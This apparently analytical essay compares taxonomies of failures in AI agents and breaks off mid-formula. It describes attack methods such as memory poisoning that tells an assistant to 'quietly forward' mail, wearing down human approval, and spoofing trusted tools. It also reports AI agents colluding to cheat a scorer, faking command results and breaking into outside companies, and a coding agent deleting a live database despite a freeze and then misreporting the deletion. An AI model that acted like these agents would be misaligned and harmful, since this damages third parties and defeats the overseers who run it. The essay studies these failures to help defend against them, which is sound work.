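Microsoft's AI Red Team attacks the company's own AI systems to find their weaknesses. According to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents*, the team started from failures it had found in this way, asked other groups in the company to vet the list, and interviewed outside developers of agents. The result has 27 entries in four boxes:

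| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| **Novel** | Harmful language between agents that reaches users; unequal treatment of users with competing needs; loss of an organisation's know-how; putting the task before people's safety | Compromised agents; added malicious agents; impersonated agents; manipulated workflows; tampering with how new agents are created; jailbreaks that several agents assemble |
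| **Existing** | Poor transparency and accountability; users' unhealthy attachment to an agent; amplified bias; posing as a human; consent without enough information; hallucinations; misread instructions | Poisoned or stolen memory; poisoned knowledge bases; indirect prompt injection; bypassed human approval; compromised tools; incorrect permissions; exhausted resources; poor isolation; excessive agency; lost records of where data came from |

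In a security failure, the system loses confidentiality, integrity or availability. A safety failure affects the "responsible implementation of AI" and typically harms users or society. A failure is "novel" if it occurs only with agents, and "existing" if it also occurs in other AI systems but matters more in agents. All six novel security failures involve an attacker and a system of several agents.

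Microsoft and Harvard's 2019 list divided failures by whether anyone intended them. Bryan and colleagues divide them by what they damage, so their security category includes accidents such as excessive agency. In their example, an agent dismisses an employee, which can happen without an attacker.

Conversely, the safety column includes failures that fit the taxonomy's definition of a security failure, because they destroy the integrity and availability of data. In one, an agent runs short of storage and deletes every existing database entry to make room for new ones. In another, a user says "get rid of it" about one record, and the agent deletes the whole table. An engineer worried about deletions would therefore have to read both columns.

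### A poisoned memory

To show how an attack on memory works, Bryan and colleagues built an email assistant on GPT-4o. It could answer an email, ignore it or notify its owner, and it decided for itself what to remember. The first email contained a planted instruction to forward messages about the company's internal code to an outside address. The testers then sent 30 ordinary emails, ten of which were about code and needed a reply.

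The attack worked for 4 of 10 emails. In the other six cases, the assistant replied without checking its memory. When the testers changed its standing instructions to encourage it to check its memory first, the success rate rose to more than 80 per cent. Ten emails are too few for a precise figure (4 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 12 to 74 per cent), but the increase clearly came from the assistant checking its memory more often. This is awkward for developers because checking memory normally makes an assistant better.

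The wording of the planted email also affected how easily the recipient could notice the attack. When instructed only to forward messages, the assistant often mentioned the forwarding in its reply. It did not mention it when instructed to reply first and then "quietly forward" the message. The assistant still handled unrelated emails correctly, so a routine check of its work might have found nothing wrong.

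Bryan and colleagues suggest requiring outside approval before anything enters an agent's memory. Researchers have since reported memory flaws to Microsoft, and Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) has a similar first principle of establishing the intent and origin of information before saving it. These checks should stop many planted instructions. They would do less about a manager's genuine request to copy in a contractor "for now", which would pass and then stay in memory after it was no longer needed. An expiry date would help more with such requests.

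### What a year of attacks added

In June 2026, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) introduced a second version with seven new failures:

- **Supply-chain compromise.** A plugin or tool description carries hostile instructions in ordinary language, with no malicious code for a scanner to find.
- **Goal hijacking.** Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's aim.
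- **Trust escalation between agents.** A compromised agent claims more authority than it has, and the agent that assigns tasks does not check.
- **Visual attacks.** An agent that operates a computer screen reads text too small for people to see.
- **Session contamination.** Information planted early in a session biases later steps, though no single step looks suspicious.
- **Plugin abuse.** An attacker exploits the Model Context Protocol, the usual standard for connecting models to tools. For example, a malicious server may override a trusted one.
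- **Capability disclosure.** The agent reveals which tools it has or when it asks for approval.

The first six need an attacker. An agent might disclose its capabilities to anyone who asks, but Microsoft includes this because its testers used such details to plan further attacks. The new entries come from a year of tests by people playing attackers, who would rarely come across an honest misunderstanding, so the entries do not show that accidents have become less important.

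The testers bypassed human approval more consistently than any other safeguard. They sent so many approval requests that users stopped reading them, or split a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless. In several tests, an outside message led to serious results, such as stolen data, without the user doing anything after starting the agent.

Microsoft recommends basing approval requests on the commands the agent is about to run rather than on the agent's own description of them. It also recommends stricter approval for actions that are hard to reverse. Both measures should work against accidents too, since an agent acting in error may also misdescribe its plan.

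### The OWASP list

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published a top ten for agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) includes real incidents for most entries. The last column gives one reasonable judgement of which entries need an attacker.

| Entry | What happens | Attacker needed? |
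|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent Goal Hijack | Hidden text redirects the agent | Yes |
| 2. Tool Misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool destructively | No |
| 3. Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent uses credentials to go beyond its intended scope | No |
| 4. Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Someone poisons a component that the agent loads as it runs | Yes |
| 5. Unexpected Code Execution | Text leads the agent to run harmful code | Usually |
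| 6. Memory and Context Poisoning | Planted information changes later behaviour | Yes |
| 7. Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Forged messages misdirect other agents | Yes |
| 8. Cascading Failures | A false signal spreads through automated systems | No |
| 9. Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A convincing explanation leads a person to approve something harmful | No |
| 10. Rogue Agents | The agent conceals things or acts on aims of its own | No |

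The last two are open to dispute. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes entry 9 as something attackers do, and rogue agents as "compromised or malicious". But a person can also approve a bad plan because the agent is confidently wrong. And there was no attacker in the incident that Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite for rogue agents, in which a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database in July 2025.

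The list's example of tool misuse, by contrast, is Amazon Q, where an intruder had planted the instructions. Classified by cause, that case belongs under goal hijacking. The overlap matters little to a developer using the list as a checklist, but anyone counting incidents by entry would need a rule for whether to classify them by what the agent did or by what caused it to do so.

OWASP's general advice is the same whatever causes a failure. Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* explains the principle of "least agency", which means giving an agent only as much autonomy as it needs for safe, limited tasks.

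### Cisco makes room for accidents

The December 2025 *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* arranges attacks in levels, much as MITRE ATLAS does. The top level has 19 objectives, which are attackers' goals, and below them are 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. Cisco omits a fourth level, the exact tools and commands, from the catalogue because they change too quickly.

The masquerading objective, for example, includes a subtechnique called trusted agent spoofing. An attacker might register a malicious tool under the same name as a company's database tool but with a higher priority. Agents that call that name then reach the attacker's tool.

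Cisco's framework is "integrated" in that it covers both attacks and harmful content, of which it lists 25 kinds, such as malware and hate speech. Cisco reasoned that the two belong together because attackers often use technical tricks to produce such content. But the framework defines objectives as attackers' goals, so it has no obvious place for an agent that deletes a database without prompting from an attacker.

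Cisco gave such cases a place in September 2026, with a new objective called Agentic Autonomy Failures. It has eight subtechniques under three techniques:

- **Excessive agency** means acting beyond the authority the agent was given.
- **Goal drift** means swapping the assigned goal for another or adding unauthorised work.
- **Reward hacking** means producing the appearance of success.

Cisco classifies the Replit deletion as excessive agency. The user had ordered a freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing, and the agent later wrongly reported that the deletion was irreversible. Cisco's label draws attention to the agent's authority, which a company can change more easily than the motives suggested by OWASP's label for the same incident, "rogue agent".

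The revision separates goal hijacking from goal drift by the source of the new goal. A failure is hijacking if a user, an attacker, a tool's response or a poisoned document introduced the goal, and drift if there is no identifiable outside instruction. An investigator who fails to find a planted instruction will therefore classify a hijacking as drift and attribute it to the agent.

Cisco has also written detailed specifications for borderline cases, which distinguish an agent that briefly goes off course and corrects itself from one that a person has to stop. Restoring lost data may remove the label for harm, but the breach of authority stays on record. Under that rule, the PocketOS agent's unauthorised use of an access token would still be recorded even though Railway recovered the data.

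### The allied guidance

Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote the guidance, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. It sorts the risks of agents into five categories:

| Category | Weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than it needs | An attacker takes over a minor tool and can then approve payments through a purchasing agent |
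| Design and configuration | The setup is insecure | A support agent checks permissions only at start-up, so an attacker can use an outdated approval |
| Behaviour | The agent acts unexpectedly or harmfully | An agent switches off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | Connections between agents and tools spread failures | Agents keep handing each other an unclear task until the system is overloaded |
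| Accountability | People cannot tell how a decision came about or who was responsible | An attacker's actions appear in the logs as the agent's normal work |

The accountability example comes from the guidance's scenario about privilege. "Structural" has a narrower meaning here than it did for Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who used it for incentives and competition between organisations.

Behaviour covers both accidents and attacks, from misread instructions to prompt injection. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an accident in Australia in August 2026, in which an AI assistant changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The user had wanted the booking but had not approved the method. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) linked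 the case to the guidance's warning about agents that find loopholes.

### Failures that spread between agents

The structural category includes failures that start as accidents and end as attacks. In the Australian Signals Directorate's scenario, a small coordination flaw makes agents plan the same work repeatedly until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then make up results, which others accept as true. While the system is in this state, one agent selects a malicious tool, whose instructions compromise a second agent. The attacker then uses the trust between agents to reach sensitive data. An incident form that records only one cause would omit either the flaw or the attacker.

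Accidents alone can add up quickly. If each of ten agents in a row introduces an error 2 per cent of the time, and none checks what it receives, the chance that the final result contains at least one error is about 18 per cent. If a check caught 90 per cent of each agent's errors before the next agent used them, the figure would fall to about 2 per cent. (These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes independent errors.)

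Adding agents to check one another also gives attackers new targets. In one example from Bryan and colleagues, a system decides by consensus, and an attacker adds ten agents that all vote the same way. In another, a prompt makes a system call its reviewing agent 100,000 times, which uses up the reviewer's allowance. A filter on users' messages can also miss forbidden text that first appears when the second-last agent writes it out for the last one.

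Microsoft's 2026 revision recommends that agents in high-risk systems prove their identity cryptographically. This would expose an impostor, but it would not catch false information that an honest agent made up by mistake.

### One deletion, two notes

Suppose a company's maintenance agent reads a note from an employee: "We don't need the old customer list any more, get rid of it." The employee means a spreadsheet, but the agent deletes the customer database. The company restores it. A month later, an outsider writes the same sentence in a support ticket, hoping for the same result, and the agent deletes the database again.

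| Scheme | Employee's note | Outsider's note |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Misread instructions (safety) | Indirect prompt injection (security) |
| OWASP | Tool Misuse | Agent Goal Hijack |
| Cisco, 2025 | No obvious place | Indirect prompt injection |
| Cisco, 2026 | Excessive agency or goal hijacking | Goal hijacking |
| Allied guidance | Behaviour (unintended) | Behaviour (malicious exploitation) |

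The employee's note is hard to classify under Cisco's revised scheme. If the agent had no authority to delete databases, the case is excessive agency. If it had that authority, Cisco's rule points to goal hijacking because the new direction came from a person, even though nobody hijacked the agent. The allied guidance avoids this difficulty by putting both cases under behaviour, but a count of behaviour incidents would not show how many were attacks. An auditor could also file both under privilege, because the agent could delete the database without anyone's approval.

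Only the writer and the motive differ, so the agent's log should record the source of everything it reads.

Keeping outsiders' tickets away from the maintenance agent would have prevented only the second deletion. Having the agent ask which list the writer meant would probably have prevented both, though an outsider who learned to name the database could still have caused the second. An approval request worded "delete all customer records" and sent to someone who knew the business would have prevented both deletions.

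### Separate tests, shared repairs

The auditing company Eticas classifies deliberate attacks under "Security and Misuse" and unintentional failures under "Reliability". *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) separates them because "threat modeling and quality assurance are different disciplines".

This is the difference between average-case and worst-case testing. A quality assurance team would measure how often realistic notes led to a wrong deletion, while a threat modeller would keep changing the outsider's note until it caused one.

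Galdon Clavell and colleagues also give figures that support separate testing, although their test covered privacy and used an old model, GPT-4-0314. Without examples, the model never revealed email addresses that testers had put in its input. After one example of a model revealing such an address, it did so 51 per cent of the time, and after three examples, 84 per cent. A test without examples would have passed the model, and averaging the three results would have understated how often it revealed addresses after seeing examples.

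Their own taxonomy does not keep the division throughout. It has a separate category for agents, which includes the case of an agent with deletion access that reads too much into an instruction. The employee's note could therefore fit either that category or Reliability.

The main arguments for integration concern divisions other than the one between accidents and attacks. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to manage AI security within ordinary cybersecurity, because AI systems run on the same networks as other systems and face many of the same threats. Cisco originally argued for combining attacks with harmful content. A better reason to combine accidents with attacks is that a single approval step can stop both, as in Zhong and colleagues' file system.

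The Eticas taxonomy can combine safety and security failures because it defines each risk once and lists the mechanisms that can cause it, each with its own tests and severity scale. For leaks of personal data, the worst severity rating starts at a rate of 30 per cent when a model reveals memorised training data and at 60 per cent when it reveals data from its current input. Galdon Clavell and colleagues set the lower threshold for memorised data because the user does not know that the model holds it. An auditor could likewise treat unwanted deletion as one risk with two mechanisms, ambiguous instructions and planted instructions. The company would then run a test for each mechanism but build the approval step only once.

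## How should a break-in by the AI system itself be classified?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to break in. The people who set their task wanted them to do something else, and no attacker had planted an instruction for them to find.

### The agents at Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a particular vulnerability in a particular program. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Some of the tasks are probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another were among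 those 198.

The agents were not supposed to communicate with each other, but those that were stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages in a software repository they all used. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what followed during six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

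Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret strings that prove a task is solved. They had also read the ExploitGym paper, which led them to expect that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated, so they spent days trying to fool it. OpenAI used no such scorer, and the agents could have had perfect scores by submitting the strings.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model sort the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and 97 had shown an interest in the scorer. That interest was the main motive for about 60, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI, by contrast, describes the break-in as an attempt to steal solutions. The two motives overlap, and Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the sorting closely. If the sorting is right, hiding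 the answers better would not have stopped most of the agents.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, and they downloaded four private code repositories. The transcripts suggest that the agents knew they were hacking, although a subheading in an early account by Fortune (2026) stated that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another refused to take part. When an agent considered emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, a second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering. But such concerns seldom changed what the agents did. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

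### Four incidents at Anthropic

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and on 30 July disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations. It disclosed a fourth in September. In each incident, the model's task was to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

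| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software, then used credentials that leaked from one of the 15 systems that installed it | Usually called its surroundings a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
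| An internal research model | Broke into accounts of unrelated third parties | Tested whether the internet was real, drew the wrong conclusion, and stopped when it realised this |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it could not abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |

Anthropic believes that all 15 systems in the PyPI case belonged to security companies, which install new packages to check them.

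In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures because the models kept describing the internet as simulated. In September, it withdrew that view and acknowledged relying too much on what Claude said it believed. It now sees two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

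The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic's researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly made that judgement in only about 1 per cent of its actions.

The researchers also replayed the incident from just before the model committed to the upload, adding signs that the target was real. The share of replays in which its output described the target as real or possibly real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. But the model acted outside its sandbox in about 45 per cent of replays, the same share as without these signs. Only an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

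Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between agents and no aim beyond the assigned task. These findings come from the company that built the models, although METR has begun an independent investigation.

Other developers have had similar incidents. CNN reported that a Meta model had entered a real company's systems during testing (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026), and The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three real companies during tests (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September 2026).

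### Two cases under six schemes

The table applies six of the schemes to the Hugging Face attack and to the Mythos 5 incident.

| Scheme | Hugging Face | Mythos 5 | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway matrix | c or d (mistake), or h (AIs that are dangerous as a group) | c or d (mistake) | Several |
| Type I and Type II | Ic if the agents are Type I, IIg if they are Type II | Ic if Type I, IIg or IIi if Type II | One for Type I, but the type is disputed |
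| Scott and Yampolskiy's agency levels | Negligent | Negligent | One, about people only |
| MITRE ATLAS | The steps match, but there is no adversary | The same | None for the cause |
| OWASP agentic list | Rogue Agents, Agent Goal Hijack, or Identity and Privilege Abuse | Rogue Agents, or Identity and Privilege Abuse | Several |
| DeepMind's four areas | Misalignment | Misalignment, or a mistake if it did not know | One for Hugging Face, two for Mythos 5 |

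Under the pathway matrix, both cases look like mistakes made before deployment (c), since the models were still in testing. But the models were already acting on other people's computers, so an analyst could argue for mistakes made after deployment (d). Cell h, where Yampolskiy put AIs that are dangerous as a group, fits the message board fairly well, although none of these systems modified itself.

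Under the scheme of Aliman and colleagues, the break-ins would count as human design mistakes if the models are Type I. If the models are Type II, the Hugging Face attack would count as deliberate (IIg). So would the Mythos 5 case, unless the model believed its own statements about a simulation, in which case it would be an honest mistake (IIi).

Scott and Yampolskiy's agency code describes only what the two companies did. "Negligent" seems right for both, since people could have foreseen the problem. The code would be the same if the agents had got into Hugging Face by accident.

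ATLAS has the same gap here as in the PocketOS case. Trend Micro, a security company, has observed that accidental cases of rogue AI often come from a weakness rather than an ATLAS technique.

The OWASP list's entry on rogue agents seems made for these cases, but Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe such agents as showing concealment as well as misalignment, and Mythos 5 hid nothing. Palo Alto Networks reads the entry more narrowly, which would exclude both cases unless an analyst calls the agents malicious. The Hugging Face case could also be classified as goal hijacking, because OpenAI partly blames messages that drew other agents away from their tasks. However, the agents that wrote those messages were asking for help with cheating and were not hostile to the agents that read them.

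DeepMind's risk areas work best on the Hugging Face case, which counts as misalignment because many of the agents wrote that they knew they were out of bounds. The classification of the Mythos 5 case depends on whether the model knew this too. Even if it didn't, "mistake" is an awkward label, because Shah and colleagues define a mistake as a short sequence of outputs that directly causes harm, and Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions.

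### Did anyone intend it?

Most of these schemes count only human intent, and no human meant to harm Hugging Face, so under them the break-in was an accident. Yet the agents picked a target, divided the work and tried something else when a method failed, which would be called an attack if 700 people had done it.

The usual definitions don't settle how to classify the break-in. It was not misuse, because no person wanted to do harm. Whether it was an accident depends on whether an AI system can count as someone who intended it. AI systems were the attackers in this case, while the AI taxonomies mostly treat attacks as things done to an AI system.

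An AI system that breaks into a network is more like a penetration tester, whom a company hires to break into its own network, than a burglar. A tester who knowingly breaks into a second company to finish the job has done wrong, even if they meant it no harm. That is close to what happened at Hugging Face. A tester whose client had said that everything on the network was a replica would have a better excuse, but the excuse would weaken as real companies' names kept appearing. Mythos 5 was in roughly this position.

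### Negligence, bad design or misalignment?

There is good evidence that OpenAI was negligent. Agents had been leaving each other messages during training since May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the repository as a message board, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, staff found that agents had gained administrator access to the repository. They made repairs, and testing resumed two days later. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not know about the breach at Hugging Face until a week after it happened.

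Anthropic's partner ran the exercises with an open internet connection, and the prompts never stated which systems were off limits. TechSpot quotes the company as calling the incidents a "failure of operational security". In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar argues that the OpenAI case was "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and that Anthropic's disclosure has the same lessons.

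Better containment would probably have prevented all of these incidents, but poor containment does not explain why the agents attacked anyone once they were out. In a separate case described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, so the open connection can't have been the mistake, and the model still took unauthorised actions.

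Design mistakes explain more of the behaviour, at least at OpenAI. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the setup, copied the original and received a reward. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model and found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing had become more common as training went on. The company had also trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it suspects that this taught them to look for unofficial ones.

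Anthropic has less evidence of this sort. It found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, which appeared during training but did not become more frequent.

Both companies call the behaviour misaligned. In the Hugging Face case, the best evidence for this is the agents' own reasoning. One agent wrote that the attack was out of scope, then went on, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In the Mythos 5 case, the best evidence is the replays, in which the model behaved the same way even when its stated view of its surroundings changed. "Reckless" describes both cases well, but none of the six schemes has a category for recklessness in machines.

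These descriptions are compatible, since OpenAI could have been negligent, designed its training badly and produced a misaligned model all at once. In the terms of Avizienis and colleagues, a reward for cheating is a fault in training, the model's resulting readiness to break rules is the error, and the break-in is the failure. Weak isolation is a separate vulnerability that let the failure reach other companies. An investigator who picks only one description may leave the other problems unrepaired.

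### An intruder at one company, an insider at another

The agents were intruders at Hugging Face but more like insiders at OpenAI, which had given them a shared credential for the repository. In May they used that credential to build their first message board, without exploiting any flaw. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model went much further and gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. That intrusion triggered an alert, which led OpenAI to discover the one at Hugging Face.

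Shah and colleagues recommend treating a powerful AI system as an untrusted insider. This is useful for planning defences because it doesn't depend on why the system misbehaves, just as limiting an employee's access helps whether the employee is a thief, has a grudge or is careless.

It is less accurate as a description of the agents. A disloyal employee normally hides from colleagues and managers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents rarely tried to deceive humans, although they worked hard to deceive the scorer and often planned how to get past automated security checks. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained command results that the agents had faked, all of them small tests of the technique. The sweeps could have missed better-hidden examples.

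### Five separate fields

One remedy, which is the author's own proposal and comes from none of these taxonomies, is to replace the single label with five separate fields:

| Field | Hugging Face | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | OpenAI set the tasks, and the agents added the aim of fooling the scorer | Anthropic and its partner |
| Who chose the act? | Hundreds of agents, some of which gave others assignments | One agent |
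| Who left the weakness? | OpenAI, the maker of the repository software, Hugging Face, and users who had exposed their credentials | Whoever misconfigured the exercise, and a security company whose scanner leaked credentials |
| Was the act authorised? | No, the instructions allowed only one vulnerability in the assigned program | No, but the prompt ordered a break-in and set no limits on where to look |
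| What did the system have reason to believe? | That the target was a real company outside the task | That it had no internet access, according to the prompt, but that it was on the real internet, according to most of the evidence |

The fields separate two cases that Scott and Yampolskiy's levels, for example, treat as the same. The last field also has a practical use. A monitor that relies on a system's account of its situation is a poor safeguard if the evidence contradicts that account. OpenAI plans to monitor its agents' written reasoning more closely, and this should work fairly well on agents like those at Hugging Face, which often wrote that they were out of bounds. But when Anthropic tried such monitors on its own incidents, they missed Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's reasoning led the monitors to treat its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which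 can block a model's actions, did catch the behaviour.

The fields can also distinguish two of Anthropic's own cases. Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but wrongly assumed that it had permission. When researchers added clues that it lacked permission, it went ahead much less often. Similar clues that the target was real hardly changed Mythos 5's behavior.

They are less reliable for judging whether clearer instructions would help. The fourth field suggests that these would have helped only at Anthropic, since OpenAI's agents already knew the limits. A reminder of the limits did stop Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of replays when it came immediately before the action, and in 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. But OpenAI reports that, in preliminary experiments, agents compromised outside infrastructure less than 1 per cent as often when they used the standard prompt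 and software of its coding product Codex. That prompt encourages them to stay within bounds. Apparently, repeating a rule can improve an agent's behaviour even when the agent already knows it.

The fifth field records what a system had reason to believe because investigators can test that, as Anthropic did with the separate copies of Mythos 5. It is much harder to establish what the model actually believed. When asked during replays whether it might be doing real harm, Mythos 5 acknowledged that it might 13 per cent of the time. The figure was 27 per cent when it was told that its answer was a private note. At least some of its answers were not honest reports, but nobody can tell which. Investigators therefore can't use the fields to settle whether its case was IIg or IIi, or whether it was misalignment or a mistake.

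They also list four parties that left weaknesses in the Hugging Face case without showing how much each contributed. They treat 700 agents as a group, although some led the attack and others held back from parts of it. A separate record for each agent would be more accurate, but most people wouldn't read that many records.

Any record also depends on who gathers the evidence. Wijk and colleagues agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they left most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught any. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the motives behind the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers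 doing the work.

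## Do the taxonomies cover known risks, and do people apply them consistently?

The largest test of Yampolskiy's approach is the MIT AI Risk Repository. Slattery and colleagues collected 74 documents that propose classifications of AI risks and copied 1,725 risks from them, in the original wording where possible. They then looked for an existing classification of causes that could cover all the risks. They chose Yampolskiy's pathway matrix because it was simple, comprehensive and clearly defined, and because the paper presenting it was among the most cited in their collection.

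Even an influential, widely cited scheme may not work, so Slattery and colleagues tried the matrix on samples of the risks and changed it where it did not fit.

### How coding changed the matrix

They first split the matrix's "cause" into whether a risk comes from inside or outside the AI system and whether anyone intends it. In this first version, the cells for AI acting independently (g and h) became "internal" and "unintentional", which did not allow for an AI system doing harm on purpose.

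Three of the researchers then coded a set of risks. They found "cause" too broad because it seemed to include intention and timing, so they replaced it with the actor behind the risk. They also noticed they chose "environment" only when a risk had no actor, so it made no sense as a kind of intention. After another round, they reduced each question to two main answers and "Other". "Actor" was changed to "entity" after an outside reviewer objected that "actor" suits AI agents but not AI tools, just as a gun is not an actor when a person shoots someone.

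Of the 1,725 risks, 1,480 had enough detail to code. The latest published version gives these shares:

| Question | Answers | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which entity causes the risk? | Human 38% | AI 42% | Other 20% |
| Is it intended? | Intentional 35% | Unintentional 35% | Other 30% |
| When does it occur? | Before deployment 13% | After deployment 62% | Other 25% |

These are shares of descriptions, not of events, so a danger that ten documents mention counts ten times even if it has never happened, and common failures that nobody wrote about are left out.

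The new scheme can classify any risk, but only because "Other" is available when the main answers don't fit. "Other" includes risks that arise between people and AI, risks with no clear actor and descriptions too vague to code. Adding up the published combinations suggests that only about half of the coded risks have a definite answer to all three questions. Some of the rest may lack one because the original documents were vague.

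The scheme can classify a break-in by an AI system. It defines "intentional" as the expected result of pursuing a goal, and an AI system can pursue a goal. Slattery and colleagues count a product as deployed once end users, and not just developers, use it. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal research model, so their attack would be coded as caused by AI, intentional and pre-deployment. Fewer than 2 per cent of the coded risks have that combination.

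Slattery and colleagues also sorted the risks by type of harm into 24 subdomains. The average document covers eight of these, and Yampolskiy's covers four. Only 7 per cent of the documents cover risks from several AI systems interacting. A scheme based on causes can therefore have a category for a risk its author never mentioned, but a developer who uses the author's examples as a checklist would miss that risk.

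### How incident databases sort real cases

Incident databases start from events that have happened. The AI Incident Database collects public reports, and its latest incident number was 1618 by the end of July (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). Its *List of taxonomies* has three schemes, each covering a different aspect of a case.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published a taxonomy of harms in *Adding structure to AI harm* (2023). It separates harm that has occurred from harm that may occur, so a near miss does not count as an injury. CSET applied it to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, then stopped.

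CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* also sorts incidents by cause, dividing intentional harm into harm by design, misuse and attacks on AI systems. Unlike Yampolskiy's matrix, it separates misuse from attacks.

The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy classifies AI incidents by what the system was for, how it worked and what technical fault made it fail. Outsiders usually know the purpose but have to infer the rest. Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, give the example of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The goal was clearly translation. An annotator can use news reports, similar incidents and expert knowledge of translation systems to infer that the system probably used a neural network, and then to identify likely faults, such as too little training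 data for the many dialects of Arabic.

Annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential". In roughly the first 12 per cent of the database, about half the labels were "known" and half "potential". Recording which labels are uncertain is useful because a guess about one incident can influence the next. For example, if annotators wrongly blamed one translation failure on scarce data, they might blame later failures on it too, partly because that cause was already in the database.

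The third scheme, MIT's, sorts by entity, intent and timing, and a language model now applies it to the incident reports. According to an undated page of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, the model classified 51 per cent of reported incidents as intentional and only 2 per cent as arising before deployment. In the repository, the shares are 35 and 13 per cent.

The gap has several possible explanations. The most common purpose of the systems in the tracker is making deepfake videos. People usually make these deliberately, and victims and journalists can see them. Accidents inside a company are easier to hide. The AI Incident Database suggests that companies keep quiet because a record of harm could help someone sue them. The difference in timing may also come from the old confusion between faults and failures, since a fault in the training data may not make the news until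 a customer gets hurt. Neither set of figures shows how often each kind of failure happens.

Databases also differ on what to include. The OECD's monitor records "hazards" as well as incidents. One entry, from November 2026, is a JP Morgan forecast that AI could displace 24 million jobs. The OECD labels this a plausible future harm, so anyone counting actual failures can leave it out.

### Would two people choose the same label?

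Simple percentages can make agreement look better than it is. Suppose two reviewers sort 100 incidents into accidents and attacks, and each finds 90 accidents and 10 attacks. Both label the same 84 incidents as accidents and the same 4 as attacks, so they agree on 88 per cent of cases. But if they had assigned labels at random in the same proportions, they would still be expected to agree on 82 per cent (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

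Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

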